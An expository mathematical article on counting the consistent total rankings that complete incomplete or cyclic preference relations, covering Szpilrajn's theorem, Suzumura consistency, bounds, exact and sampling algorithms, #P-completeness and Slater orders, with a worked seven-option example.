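# Counting the coherent completions of incomplete or cyclic preference orderings

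## Incomplete preferences, cyclic preferences and what it takes to complete them

A coherent completion of a set of preferences is a full ranking of the options that keeps every preference the agent already has and supplies the missing ones. The idea comes from order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies rankings. Decision theorists and economists use it because the agents in their standard models can rank everything, and few people can. Someone may have no preference between two careers without finding them equally good, or may prefer holiday A to B, B to C, and C to A. The number of consistent rankings such an agent could settle on is one measure of how much their present preferences leave open.

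Suppose Ana is choosing a week's holiday. She prefers a week by the sea with breakfast included (S⁺) to the same week without it (S), and she has no preference between either of these and a week's walking in the hills (H). Three options can be put in six orders, but three of these rank S above S⁺, which contradicts Ana's one preference. Any of the other three could replace her preferences: S⁺, S, H; S⁺, H, S; or H, S⁺, S.

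The philosopher John Broome describes a man named Maurice whose preferences form a cycle. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision-theory textbook, uses the case as an exercise. Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over staying at home because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Each of the six possible strict rankings of the three options contradicts at least one of these choices, so no ranking completes his preferences.

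The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose money. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, retell a version by Howard Raiffa. Mr Jones compares properties A, B and C on cost, space and location, and prefers whichever of two is better on more of these criteria. He ends up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. He owns A. A realtor offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, each time for a small premium. Mr Jones accepts every trade and owns A again, having paid three premiums.

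### Preferences, gaps and cycles

An agent compares n options two at a time. We write x ≻ y if the agent strictly prefers x to y, and x ~ y if the agent is indifferent, meaning they find the two equally good. The agent's preference relation is the collection of all these comparisons. Two of the usual axioms of rational preference are completeness and transitivity. Completeness, which Ana violates, requires that exactly one of x ≻ y, y ≻ x and x ~ y hold for every pair. Transitivity, which Maurice violates, requires that x ≻ z whenever x ≻ y and y ≻ z, and likewise for indifference.

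A gap is a pair of options between which there is neither preference nor indifference. Chan and Pak (2023), in *Linear Extensions of Finite Posets*, call such options "parallel" or "incomparable". A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, as Maurice's does. A partial order is a transitive relation without cycles, and it may have gaps. A total order ranks all the options without gaps, ties or cycles, and there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 total orders of n options. When an order is written as a list, better options come first.

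A preference between every pair of options does not guarantee a ranking, because the preferences can form a cycle. A tournament is a relation with exactly one strict preference for every pair, like the results of a round-robin competition without draws. Three options allow 2³ = 8 tournaments, of which six are total orders and two are cycles, one in each direction. Seven options have 21 pairs and allow 2²¹ = 2,097,152 tournaments, of which only 5,040 have no cycles.

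Agents rarely state every comparison that their other comparisons imply. The transitive closure of a relation adds x ≻ z wherever a chain of strict preferences leads from x to z. If the relation has no cycles, its closure is a partial order. It is transitive because joining two chains gives another chain, and irreflexive because a chain from x back to x would be a cycle. If the relation has a cycle, its closure contains x ≻ x, a preference for an option over itself, for every option x in the cycle.

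A utility function assigns a number u(x) to each option, and it represents the agent's preferences if u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y, and u(x) = u(y) exactly when x ~ y. No utility function can represent a cycle, since no numbers satisfy u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x). None can represent a gap either, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. A total order has infinitely many utility functions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who ranks tea over coffee over milk. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Counting orders is therefore different from measuring the space of utility functions.

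### Why a gap is not a tie

A gap differs from a tie, although in both cases the agent prefers neither option. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose Ana were indifferent between S and H. She prefers S⁺ to S, so S⁺ would be at least as good as H by transitivity. If H were also at least as good as S⁺, then S would be at least as good as S⁺, which contradicts her preference for S⁺ over S. She would therefore prefer S⁺ to H, and the same argument shows that any improvement, however small, breaks a tie. Ana has no preference between S⁺ and H, so she has a gap between S and H.

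The test can show that S and H form a gap, but not that they are tied. Had the breakfast tipped the balance, S and H might still have formed a gap, because a partial order can have S⁺ ≻ S and S⁺ ≻ H while leaving S and H unranked. To establish a tie, one would have to find that every improvement to either option breaks it. A single observed choice will not reveal a gap either, since an agent who has to choose picks something. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns that even preference and indifference are hard to tell apart from a single choice, because an indifferent agent may have picked at random.

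If Ana were indifferent between S and H, her preferences would have only one completion, with S⁺ on top and S and H tied. Because she has preference gaps instead of a tie, there are three completions.

### Szpilrajn's theorem

A relation with gaps but no cycles always has at least one completion, called a linear extension. Szpilrajn (1930) proved this for finite and infinite partial orders in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, and credited earlier, unpublished proofs to Stefan Banach, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Alfred Tarski.

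For finitely many options the proof needs nothing beyond the definitions. Start from a partial order. (If the agent's stated comparisons contain no cycle but are not yet transitive, take their closure first.)

1. Pick a gap, say between x and y, and add x ≻ y.
2. Close the relation under transitivity. The new comparisons are exactly those of the form u ≻ v, where u is x or something above x, and v is y or something below y.
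3. Check that no cycle has arisen. The old relation had none, so a cycle would have to run through the new step x ≻ y. Follow it onward from y until it next arrives at x. That stretch uses only old comparisons, and because the old relation was transitive, it already contained y ≻ x. But then x and y were not a gap.
4. Repeat with the next gap. Each round fills at least one gap and opens none, and n options have only n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the process ends. The result has no gaps and no cycles, and it contains every original comparison because no step removes any.

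The effect of step 2 can be large or small. Suppose an agent has only the preferences p ≻ q and r ≻ s, which leaves four gaps. Adding q ≻ r fills all four and gives the order p, q, r, s, while adding r ≻ q fills only one. According to *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017), the crucial point in Szpilrajn's own argument is likewise how the added pair relates to the further pairs that transitivity brings in.

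One can also complete a relation without cycles on a finite set more quickly by listing any option that has nothing above it, removing it, and repeating with the rest. Such an option always exists, because otherwise one could keep moving to a better option forever, and in a finite set this would eventually lead back to an earlier option, forming a cycle.

With infinitely many options, the rounds of the longer proof may never end, so the usual proof uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice. Consider all the partial orders that extend the given one. The union of any nested family of these, in which one of any two extends the other, is again a partial order that extends the original. Zorn's lemma then yields an extension that cannot be extended further. This extension has no gaps, because otherwise steps 1 to 3 would enlarge it. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens,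 2025) gives a computer-checked proof along these lines, in a version that also allows ties. The proof is not constructive, so it shows that a completion exists without giving a procedure for finding one. The result needs some form of the axiom of choice. The counts are unaffected because they concern finite sets of options.

### What all the completions have in common

The proof works equally well if step 1 chooses y ≻ x instead of x ≻ y. So for every gap there is a completion that puts x above y and another that puts y above x. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, state this as a lemma, refer to Szpilrajn for the proof, and use it to prove a theorem. If we take one completion of each kind for every gap, the intersection of all these completions is the original partial order, because each completion keeps every original comparison and, for each gap, two of them rank x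 and y in opposite ways.

It follows that x ≻ y belongs to a partial order exactly when x ranks above y in every one of its completions. The full list of completions therefore determines the original preferences, including the gaps. A partial order has exactly one completion only if it is already total, since even one gap yields at least two.

Dushnik and Miller define the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of total orders that together agree on exactly its comparisons. The dimension can be far smaller than the number of completions. Ana's preferences have three completions but dimension 2, because S⁺ ≻ S ≻ H and H ≻ S⁺ ≻ S agree only that S⁺ ≻ S. An agent with no preferences among seven options has 5,040 completions and still dimension 2, since any order and its reverse disagree about every pair.

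### "Coherent completions" in decision theory

The phrase "coherent completion" comes from the philosopher Caspar Hare, whose 2010 article "Take the Sugar" asked what an agent with incomplete preferences may rationally choose. His rule, prospectism, permits an option if no alternative has higher expected utility under at least one coherent completion of the agent's preferences. Hare's completions are utility functions, so many of them share the same order. When Ana can see which holidays she is choosing among, the rule permits S⁺ and H, because each comes first in some completion, and forbids S.

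The choice is harder if Ana cannot see what she is choosing. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for S and which a voucher for H, and someone then puts a dollar in the left-hand box. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening. Under every completion the left box has the higher expected utility, since it offers the same even chance of S or H plus a dollar, so prospectism requires Ana to take it. But if a dollar is too little to give her a preference between S and H, she knows that, however the coin fell, she has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield (2014) rejected prospectism for this reason. The dispute is over whether agreement among all the completions binds an agent who has not adopted any of them.

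Martin Peterson (2015) objected that prospectism permits too much. Suppose Ana holds S⁺. She may swap it for H, because some completion ranks H above S⁺, and then swap H for S, because some completion ranks S above H. She prefers S⁺ to S, so she then pays a little to swap S for S⁺, and ends up with what she started with, minus the money. No single completion permits both of the first two swaps, because H ≻ S⁺, S ≻ H and S⁺ ≻ S would form a cycle. An agent who kept to one completion would therefore never make all three trades.

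### When the relation contains indifferences

When the comparisons include indifferences as well as strict preferences, the absence of strict cycles no longer guarantees that some ranking keeps them all. Suppose an agent has x ≻ y, y ~ z and z ~ x. These comparisons contain no strict cycle, but no ranking, even one with ties, keeps all three, because its utilities would have to satisfy u(x) > u(y) = u(z) = u(x).

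Economists use the term ordering extension for a complete and transitive relation, ties allowed, that extends a given one. Zeller and Stevens state two requirements: the extension must contain every comparison in the original, and strict preferences must stay strict. Without the second requirement, a relation that ranks all options as equally good would extend every relation on those options.

Kotaro Suzumura proved in 1976 that a preference relation has an ordering extension if and only if it has no cycle containing a strict preference. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) calls such a relation Suzumura-consistent and defines the condition in terms of chains a₁ ≿ a₂ ≿ … ≿ aₖ, where x ≿ y means that the agent finds x at least as good as y. Every such chain must imply that a₁ ≿ aₖ or that a₁ and aₖ are incomparable, which rules out aₖ ≻ a₁.

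The condition is necessary because the chain gives a₁ ≿ aₖ in any complete and transitive extension, so the preference aₖ ≻ a₁ could not stay strict. To show that it is sufficient, we take the transitive closure of the relation. A strict preference x ≻ y would become a tie only if some chain led from y back up to x, which the condition rules out. We can then fill the gaps in the closure as Szpilrajn did.

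Bossert and Suzumura show that the condition is stronger than the absence of strict cycles and weaker than transitivity. They also argue that it is exactly what an agent needs to avoid the money pump. An agent with x ≻ y, y ~ z and z ~ x shows why. If it starts with x, it will swap x for z and then z for y, because it is indifferent at each step, and it will then pay to get x back.

If every comparison is strict, Suzumura's condition reduces to the absence of cycles, and preferences that meet it can also be completed to a total order without ties. If there are indifferences, one can group the options that must tie and count the orders of the resulting groups, where an option that need not tie with any other forms its own group. The grouping has to follow chains of indifference, because if x ~ y and y ~ z, every ordering extension ties x with z, even if the agent never compared them.

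### Seven options with gaps and a cycle

A single relation can have both defects at once. Let an agent have seven options, a to g, and these seven comparisons:

a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ d, c ≻ e, e ≻ f, f ≻ g, g ≻ b.

The only cycle in these comparisons is b ≻ c ≻ e ≻ f ≻ g ≻ b, which has five steps. Neither a nor d can lie on a cycle, because nothing beats a and d beats nothing. Each of the other five options beats only one of the others in that group, so they cannot form a second cycle.

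Seven options have 5,040 possible total orders, and none of them satisfies all seven comparisons. Any total order must place one member of the cycle (b, c, e, f and g) below the other four, but the comparisons rank that option above its successor in the cycle.

The agent compares only 7 of the 21 pairs, which leaves 14 gaps. In nine of these, chains of preference connect the two options in one direction only. These chains lead from a to each of c, d, e, f and g, and from each of b, e, f and g to d. The other five gaps (b and e, b and f, c and f, c and g, e and g) are the diagonals of the cycle, and chains connect them in both directions. For example, b ≻ c ≻ e leads from b to e, and e ≻ f ≻ g ≻ b leads back.

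Transitivity does not settle all nine pairs, because most of their chains run through the cycle and depend on where it is broken. For example, the agent ranks a above f through the chain a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ e ≻ f. If b ≻ c is removed, no chain connects a with f, and that pair becomes a free gap.

A cyclic relation must therefore be modified before it can be completed. Okumura (2023), in *Consistent Linear Orders for Supermajority Rules*, faces the same problem with rankings that aggregate many people's preferences. He modifies the cyclic relation in two ways, by its transitive closure and by a closure based on Suzumura's condition. For the seven options, a smaller change is enough. Removing any one of the five comparisons in the cycle leaves six comparisons and no cycle, so by Szpilrajn's theorem at least one total order keeps all six.

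## Counting the total orders that respect a relation without cycles

If we drop b ≻ c from the seven-option relation, the six remaining comparisons (a ≻ b, c ≻ d, c ≻ e, e ≻ f, f ≻ g and g ≻ b) have 29 completions. Every completion contains the chain c ≻ e ≻ f ≻ g ≻ b, so only the positions of a and d vary. Option a can go in any of five places above b, one at the top and four inside the chain. Option d must come below c, which leaves it five places if a is at the top and six for each of a's other four places. The total is 5 + 4 × 6 = 29.

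Most relations are harder to break into parts by hand. The usual procedure is to check the relation for cycles, bound the count, and compute it exactly if the relation is small or has a regular shape. Otherwise, one estimates the count from random samples.

### Preparing the relation

The listing procedure from the previous section also tests for cycles, because it lists every option exactly when there is no cycle. With all seven original comparisons, it removes a and then stops, because each of the six remaining options has another of them above it. Without b ≻ c, it lists all seven options.

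The next step is to add the six comparisons that transitivity implies: c is above f, g and b; e is above g and b; and f is above b. Together with the six stated comparisons, these cover 12 of the 21 pairs and leave nine gaps. Five are between a and each of c, d, e, f and g, and four are between d and each of b, e, f and g.

Indifferences also need to be handled before counting. If the agent finds a and d equally good, a program that can't record ties might leave the pair blank and report 29 completions. But the tie puts a below c, because c ≻ d, and d above b, because a ≻ b. If we merge a and d into one option, it has four possible places between c and b, so there are four completions.

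### Bounding the count

Chan and Pak collect bounds that hold for every partial order. The simplest is that an order with k gaps has at most 2ᵏ completions, because any two different completions must fill at least one gap differently. The seven options have nine gaps, so they have at most 2⁹ = 512 completions.

A second upper bound uses antichains, which are sets of options in which every two form a gap. The width, w, is the size of the largest antichain. If we build a completion from the top, the candidates for each place form an antichain, so there are at most w of them. This means n options have at most wⁿ completions. The seven options have width 3, because a, d and e form an antichain and no four options do. This gives 3⁷ = 2,187, a weaker bound than 512.

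Splitting the options into chains of sizes c₁, c₂, …, cₗ and ignoring every comparison between different chains gives a much better upper bound. Ignoring comparisons can only add completions, so their number is at most n!/(c₁! c₂! ⋯ cₗ!), the number of ways to interleave the chains. With the chain c, e, f, g, b and the single options a and d, the bound is 7!/5! = 42.

If we split the options into antichains of sizes a₁, a₂, …, aₘ, there are at least a₁! a₂! ⋯ aₘ! completions. This is obvious if the antichains form layers, with everything in one layer above everything in the next, because we can then order each layer freely. Chan and Pak credit Bochkov and Petrov with the proof that it holds for any split into antichains. We need this stronger version for the seven options because option a has a gap with both c and e, so all three would have to share a layer, but c ≻ e. The best split puts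 a, d and e together and leaves the other four options on their own, which gives 3! = 6. The true count of 29 lies between 6 and 42.

The antichain bound follows from an inequality that the survey credits to Edelman, Hibi and Stanley and to Stachowiak. Write N(P) for the number of completions of a partial order P, and P − x for the same order without the option x. For any antichain A,

N(P) ≥ the sum of N(P − x) over all x in A.

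Applying this inequality to the first antichain of the split gives a sum of a₁ terms. Removing one member of that antichain leaves antichains of sizes a₁ − 1, a₂, …, aₘ, so by induction each term is at least (a₁ − 1)! a₂! ⋯ aₘ!, and the sum is at least a₁! a₂! ⋯ aₘ!. The two sides of the inequality for an antichain A are equal exactly when A contains one member of every chain that cannot be made longer. The antichain {a, d, e} does, and the counts after removing each of its members, 5, 5 and 19, add up to 29.

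These bounds are valid only if the relation includes the implied comparisons. None of the six stated comparisons is between two of a, d, e and g, or between two of b, c and f, so these sets can be mistaken for antichains. That mistake would give a false lower bound of 4! × 3! = 144, about five times the true count.

The two bounds can be far apart. Twenty options in two chains of ten, with no comparisons between the chains, have 184,756 completions. The chain bound equals this number, but the best antichain split, into ten pairs, gives only 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

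### Removing the top option

Every completion begins with an option that nothing beats. If that option is x, the rest of the list is a completion of P − x. So N(P) is the sum of N(P − x) over every unbeaten option x. An empty set of options has one completion. In the running example, the first option is a or c. Removing a leaves 5 completions and removing c leaves 24, which again gives 29.

Without stored results, this recursion goes through every completion separately. Storing results saves work because different sequences of removals often lead to the same remaining set. For example, removing a and c in either order leaves b, d, e, f and g. The table shows the number of completions for every set that can remain. A dash marks a set that cannot remain, because we never remove d before c or b before a.

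| Remaining part of the chain | a and d also remain | only d | only a | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, e, f, g, b | 29 | 5 | – | – |
| e, f, g, b | 24 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| f, g, b | 15 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| g, b | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| none | – | 1 | – | 1 |

A program fills the table from the bottom up. The entry 24, for example, is 15 + 5 + 4, because e, a or d can come next. The table has only 20 entries, compared with the 128 subsets of the seven options.

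*Exact exponential algorithms for two poset problems* (Kozma, 2019) gives the general running time. There are at most 2ⁿ entries and each needs at most about n steps, so the computation takes at most about n · 2ⁿ steps. For 20 options that is about 21 million steps, compared with about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ total orders. Memory is usually a tighter limit than time, because 30 options can need over a billion entries, each of which may be a number of more than 30 digits.

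The number of table entries depends on the shape of the relation as well as on n. The table is largest when the agent has no preferences at all, since all 2ⁿ subsets can remain, even though the number of total orders is then simply n!. Relations of small width need far fewer entries. If no more than w options are ever mutually unranked, the table has at most (n/w + 1)ʷ entries, which is about 40,000 for 100 options and width 3.

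### Trees and other regular shapes

Counting is easier when the options fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, because one can order each group separately and then interleave the two lists. If the groups have p and q options, the total count is the product of their separate counts and (p + q)!/(p! q!), the number of ways to interleave the lists.

Together with the recursion, this rule gives a closed formula for tree-shaped relations, in which every option has at most one immediate superior. For each option x, let h(x) be the number of options in the branch that starts at x, including x itself. The number of completions is

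n! divided by the product of all the h(x).

The formula follows by induction on the number of options. In a single tree with n options, the root must come first, so the tree has as many completions as the n − 1 options below the root. By induction, that number is (n − 1)! divided by the product of h(x) over those options. Since h(root) = n, multiplying the numerator and denominator by n gives the formula. For several separate trees, the factorials in the interleaving rule cancel and leave the same expression.

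The running example is not a tree, because b has two immediate superiors, a and g. But we can still use the formula by ignoring a ≻ b and then subtracting the orders that violate it. Without a ≻ b, option a stands alone and the other six form a tree with c at the root. The branch sizes greater than 1 are 6, 4, 3 and 2, so there are 5,040/144 = 35 orders. The orders to subtract have b ≻ a, which puts a at the end of the chain. The branch sizes greater than 1 are then 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2, so there are 5,040/840 = 6 such orders. That leaves 35 − 6 = 29 orders that respect the relation.

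Deleting an option can also lose implied comparisons. Suppose option g becomes unavailable and someone deletes the comparisons that mention it. The remaining comparisons, a ≻ b, c ≻ d, c ≻ e and e ≻ f, form two trees, which together have 720/16 = 45 completions. But the agent still ranks f above b, because f ≻ g and g ≻ b. Restoring that comparison reduces the count to 19. The recursion avoids this error because it removes options only from the top, so it never breaks a chain between two remaining options.

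Series-parallel relations are another regular class. They are built from single options by repeatedly placing two relations side by side or putting one entirely above the other. The interleaving rule gives the count for two relations side by side, and the counts multiply when one relation is entirely above the other. The running example is not series-parallel because the only comparisons among a, b, c and d are a ≻ b, c ≻ b and c ≻ d, a pattern that no series-parallel relation contains.

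A more general rule uses modules, which are groups of options that all stand in the same relation to every option outside the group. *Linear extensions and directed clique counts via modular partitions* (2026) cites a 1987 result that lets us count the orderings of each module separately, replace the module with a chain of the same size, count the orderings of the simplified relation, and multiply the counts. For instance, if three options all rank below x and have no other comparisons, even with each other, we can count as if they formed a chain and multiply by 3! = 6.

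### Sparse relations

Many relations have few comparisons but no regular shape. *Counting Linear Extensions of Sparse Posets* (Kangas, Hankala and colleagues, 2016) adds the interleaving rule to the table method, so that the program counts each group separately whenever the remaining options split into unconnected groups. In the running example, this happens as soon as c is removed, because d then has no comparisons left.

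The amount of work such a program does can depend heavily on whether it removes options from the top or from the bottom. Suppose an agent ranks n − 1 options above x and has no preferences among them. If we work from the top, the remaining options stay connected through x, and the table needs an entry for nearly every subset. If we remove x from the bottom first, the rest splits into single options, and the answer is (n − 1)!. Kangas and colleagues remove from whichever end has fewer options, and found that on random relations this rule nearly always picked the better end.

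The tests used random sparse relations of 30 to 100 options and denser two-level relations of 30 to 60. Each method had 20 minutes of processor time and 30 gigabytes of memory per relation. On every relation, the new program was faster than the plain table method, a variant with an additional splitting rule, and an older method that fixes one option and sums over the ways of dividing the rest into those above it and those below. Its lead was largest when each option had only a few immediate neighbours on one side, and much smaller on the dense two-level relations, which seldom split into separate parts.

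Their second algorithm works differently. It first counts the ways to give each option a position from 1 to k so that every comparison holds, with several options allowed to share a position. Call this number M(k). An alternating sum over k then removes the assignments with shared positions:

N(P) = the sum over k from 1 to n of (−1)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (n choose k) × M(k).

For two options with a gap, M(1) = 1 and M(2) = 4, so the count is 4 − 2 × 1 = 2, which matches the two possible orders. Computing M(k) is easy for sparse relations because each comparison involves only two options, so a program can sum over the positions of one option at a time.

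The algorithm takes on the order of nᵗ⁺⁴ steps, where t is the treewidth of the cover graph. The cover graph joins two options if one is directly above the other with nothing in between. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a t-by-t grid has treewidth t. Kangas and colleagues ran the algorithm on relations of 30 to 100 options built by joining small grids. At treewidth 2, it was faster than the table methods on the larger relations. At treewidth 3 and 4, even the plain table method was faster within the time limit, though the table methods tended to run out of memory around that point.

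Because t appears in the exponent, the running time rises steeply with treewidth. In *Counting Linear Extensions*, Eiben, Ganian and colleagues (2016) showed that this is probably unavoidable. No algorithm can run in time equal to a fixed power of n multiplied by a factor that depends only on t, unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same. They found such an algorithm for the case where t is instead the treewidth of the graph that joins every two options that form a gap. This algorithm suits agents whose preferences are nearly complete, with a few gaps around each option.

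For series-parallel relations, the specialised rules are better than either general algorithm. *Bayesian Inference for Vertex-Series-Parallel Partial Orders* (2023) reports that counting with these rules was faster and more reliable than using LEcount, the program that Kangas and colleagues published, especially for large and complicated relations.

### Why no fast method works for every relation

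Finding one completion is easy, since the listing procedure always produces one, but counting them all is harder. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the problems that ask how many solutions something has, where a computer can check any proposed solution quickly. An example is counting the ways to assign true and false to the variables of a logical formula that make it true. A problem is #P-complete if it is in #P and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A fast method for any #P-complete problem would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false.

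Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting completions is #P-complete. They conjectured that this remains true for relations of height two, which contain no chain of three options. An agent has such preferences if they divide the options into good ones and bad ones, prefer some of the good to some of the bad, and have no other preferences. Dittmer and Pak proved the conjecture in *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* (2020).

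Their proof shows how to count the completions of any relation P if one can count those of two-level relations.

1. Give each of the n options x a copy x′, and rank x above y′ whenever x = y or x ≻ y in P. The originals have nothing above them and the copies have nothing below them, so there are only two levels.
2. Some completions of this new relation alternate between originals and copies. In these, each option must be followed directly by its own copy, and the originals appear in an order that completes P. So there are exactly N(P) alternating completions.
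3. To separate these from the rest, choose a prime p between n and n² and place p − 2 extra options above each copy. The total count for the enlarged relation then has the same remainder on division by p as N(P), apart from a known sign, because the contributions of the non-alternating completions are all divisible by p.
4. Repeat this for every prime between n and n². The product of these primes is greater than n!, and N(P) is at most n!, so the remainders determine N(P) exactly.

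*Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets* (Dittmer and Pak, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, also proves that the problem is #P-complete for relations of dimension two, which contain exactly the comparisons that two rankings share. Such relations arise when an agent judges options by two criteria and prefers one option to another only if it is better on both. The Kemeny rankings of two conflicting rankings, covered in a later section, are the completions of such a relation. The proof turns logical formulas into orders and relies on components that Dittmer and Pak found by computer. The running example has dimension two, since its comparisons are exactly those shared by the rankings a, c, e, f, g, b, d and c, d, e, f, g, a, b.

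These results concern how running time grows in the worst case, where there has been recent progress. For decades the n · 2ⁿ table method had the best known guarantee for arbitrary relations. Kozma improved this to about 1.8172ⁿ steps for relations of dimension two. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (Oka, 2026) then gave an algorithm for all relations that takes about 1.791ⁿ steps, answering a question Mikko Koivisto posed in 2013. Oka developed the algorithm with the help of the AI systems Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT and checked the proofs himself.

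Oka avoids storing separate entries for options that have become interchangeable. The algorithm sets aside an antichain and runs the table over the other options. For each member of the antichain, it tries each option below that member as the one that comes first in the completion, and calls that option the member's deadline. Once everything above a member is in place, its deadline is the only constraint left, so the table needs to record only how many available members have each deadline. At 40 options, 1.791ⁿ is about 80 times smaller than 2ⁿ, but both figures leave out factors that grow as a power of n, so we can't infer from them which program would finish first.

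Oka's algorithm also needs about 1.791ⁿ units of memory. The classical way to save memory is to split the completion in the middle. For each set of options that could fill the top half, one multiplies the number of ways to order that half by the number of ways to order the bottom half, then adds up the products over all such sets. This needs very little memory but takes about 4ⁿ steps. Kozma and Tan (2026), in *Faster polynomial-space algorithms for poset problems*, reduced the time to about 2.829ⁿ by leaving the largest antichain out of the splitting and putting its members back at the end, using the same kind of subtraction that gave 35 − 6 above. For 40 options this is about a million times fewer steps than 4ⁿ, but still around 10¹⁸.

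### Estimating the count from random completions

For larger relations without a structure that makes counting easier, the practical choice is to estimate the number of orders. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026), which infers partial orders from the recorded actions of AI agents, also describes using exact tables for small cases, splitting into components for sparse relations of moderate size, and sampling for the rest.

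The basic sampling method is a random walk from one completion to another. Harris (2011), in *Counting Linear Extensions of a Partial Order*, describes the version by Alexander Karzanov and Leonid Khachiyan. The walk starts at any completion. At each step, it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it picks one of the n − 1 neighbouring pairs at random and swaps the two options if they form a gap.

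After enough steps, every completion is equally likely. A swap is as likely as its reverse, so if all the completions are equally likely at one step, they still are at the next. The walk can also get from any completion to any target completion by moving the target's first option to the top one swap at a time, then its second option to second place, and so on. None of these swaps breaks a comparison, because the starting order and the target both respect every comparison. The pauses keep the walk from alternating forever between two sets of completions.

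The mixing time is the number of steps the walk needs to come close to this uniform distribution. Karzanov and Khachiyan's analysis, as Harris presents it, gave a bound proportional to n⁶ log n. Bubley and Dyer, and Wilson, later reduced this to n³ log n. Wang (2026) proves in *Optimal mixing of random-to-random shuffling on linear extensions* that a different walk needs only on the order of n log n steps for any relation. Each step of this walk picks two positions at random and carries the option at the first position towards the second, swapping it past each neighbour in turn. If the carried option may not pass the next one, it stays where it is and the blocking option moves on in its place. Each step involves up to n − 1 swaps, so the total work is on the order of n² log n.

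Wang's bound is explicit enough to calculate with. Let ε be the largest error we will accept in the probability of any set of completions. The number of steps needed is at most

log(log N(P) / 2ε²) / −log(1 − 1/n),

rounded up. For the running example with ε = 0.01, that is 64 steps. We do not need to know N(P) in advance, because we can replace it by n!. For 100 options, 1,435 steps are enough, whatever the agent's preferences are.

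We can estimate the number of completions from random samples by adding comparisons one at a time and estimating what share of the completions survives each addition. The samples don't give the count directly, because in a large relation the same completion will hardly ever come up twice. In the running example, adding c ≻ a, f ≻ a, g ≻ a, g ≻ d, a ≻ d and b ≻ d in turn reduces the count from 29 to 24, 12, 6, 3, 2 and finally 1. The surviving shares are 24/29, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 1/29, so the original count is 1 divided by the product.

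These shares are unknown, but a sampler can estimate each one by drawing completions of the current relation. Small shares are hard to estimate well, so one always adds whichever of x ≻ y and y ≻ x is more common. It is a famous open question whether an incomplete relation always has an unranked pair for which each order appears in at least a third of the completions. Multiplying the shares compounds their errors, so each estimate has to be considerably more accurate than the final answer.

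*An optimal (ε,δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables* (2017) gives the number of samples needed to count completions by fixing the last option first, then the second-to-last, and so on. Some option is last in at least 1/n of the completions, so the share estimated at each step need not be smaller than 1/n. Coming within a fraction ε of the true count with probability 1 − δ takes roughly 2n² ln(4/δ)/ε² samples, or about 8.8 million for 100 options, an error of at most 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence. *Using TPA to count linear extensions* (2010) offers another way to turn samples into a count. According to Harris, its running time is proportional to n³ log n times the square of log N(P), so it is quicker when the relation has few completions.

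All of this assumes that the walk has run long enough. Suppose we start the neighbour-swapping walk on the running example at a, c, e, f, g, b, d and stop after ten steps. Five completions have a above c, so we estimate the total as 5 divided by the share of samples with a above c. The true share is 5/29, or about 17 per cent. At each step the walk swaps a and c with probability at most 1/12, so after ten steps a is still above c in at least (11/12)¹⁰, or 42 per cent, of the samples. The estimate would be at most 12 instead of 29. Taking more samples does not help, because a million ten-step walks would give the same wrong answer with very little variation. Some samplers avoid the problem by running for a random length of time and returning a completion drawn exactly uniformly when they stop. Wang cites one by Mark Huber with an expected running time proportional to n³ log n.

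Beichl and Jensen (2019), in *A Sequential Importance Sampling Algorithm for Estimating Linear Extensions*, argued that the random-walk results, despite their guarantees, had not led to a practical method. They started from a simpler technique by Donald Knuth, which builds one completion from the top, choosing at random among the options that could come next, and multiplies the numbers of choices available at each place. On average, this product equals the number of completions, because a run produces any given completion with probability 1 divided by that completion's product.

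However, the results of single runs vary widely. In the running example, a run that produces a, c, d, e, f, g, b has two choices at the first place, two at the third and one everywhere else, so it returns 4. A run that produces c, e, f, g, a, b, d returns 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216. Beichl and Jensen reduce this variation by making some choices more likely than others and dividing by the probability of each choice instead of multiplying by the number of choices. If the first choice were c with probability 24/29 and a with probability 5/29, and later choices followed the table in the same way, every run would return exactly 29. Calculating those probabilities requires the counts we are trying to find, so a practical method has to approximate them.

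## Counting the smallest repairs of a cyclic relation

A relation with a cycle has no completions, so the methods of the previous section have nothing to count. We can study cycles separately in tournaments, where the agent ranks every pair of options and cycles are the only possible fault. An agent with cyclic preferences has to reverse some of them to reach a total order. In a 1961 article in *Biometrika*, Patrick Slater proposed reversing as few as possible. A total order that requires the fewest reversals is a Slater order, and the number of reversals is the Slater index of the tournament.

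Maurice, who prefers staying at home to Rome, Rome to the mountains and the mountains to staying at home, has three Slater orders. The rankings home > Rome > mountains, Rome > mountains > home, and mountains > home > Rome each reverse one of his preferences, and the other three each reverse two. Slater's rule eliminates half of the rankings but does not help Maurice choose a holiday, because each option comes first in one Slater order.

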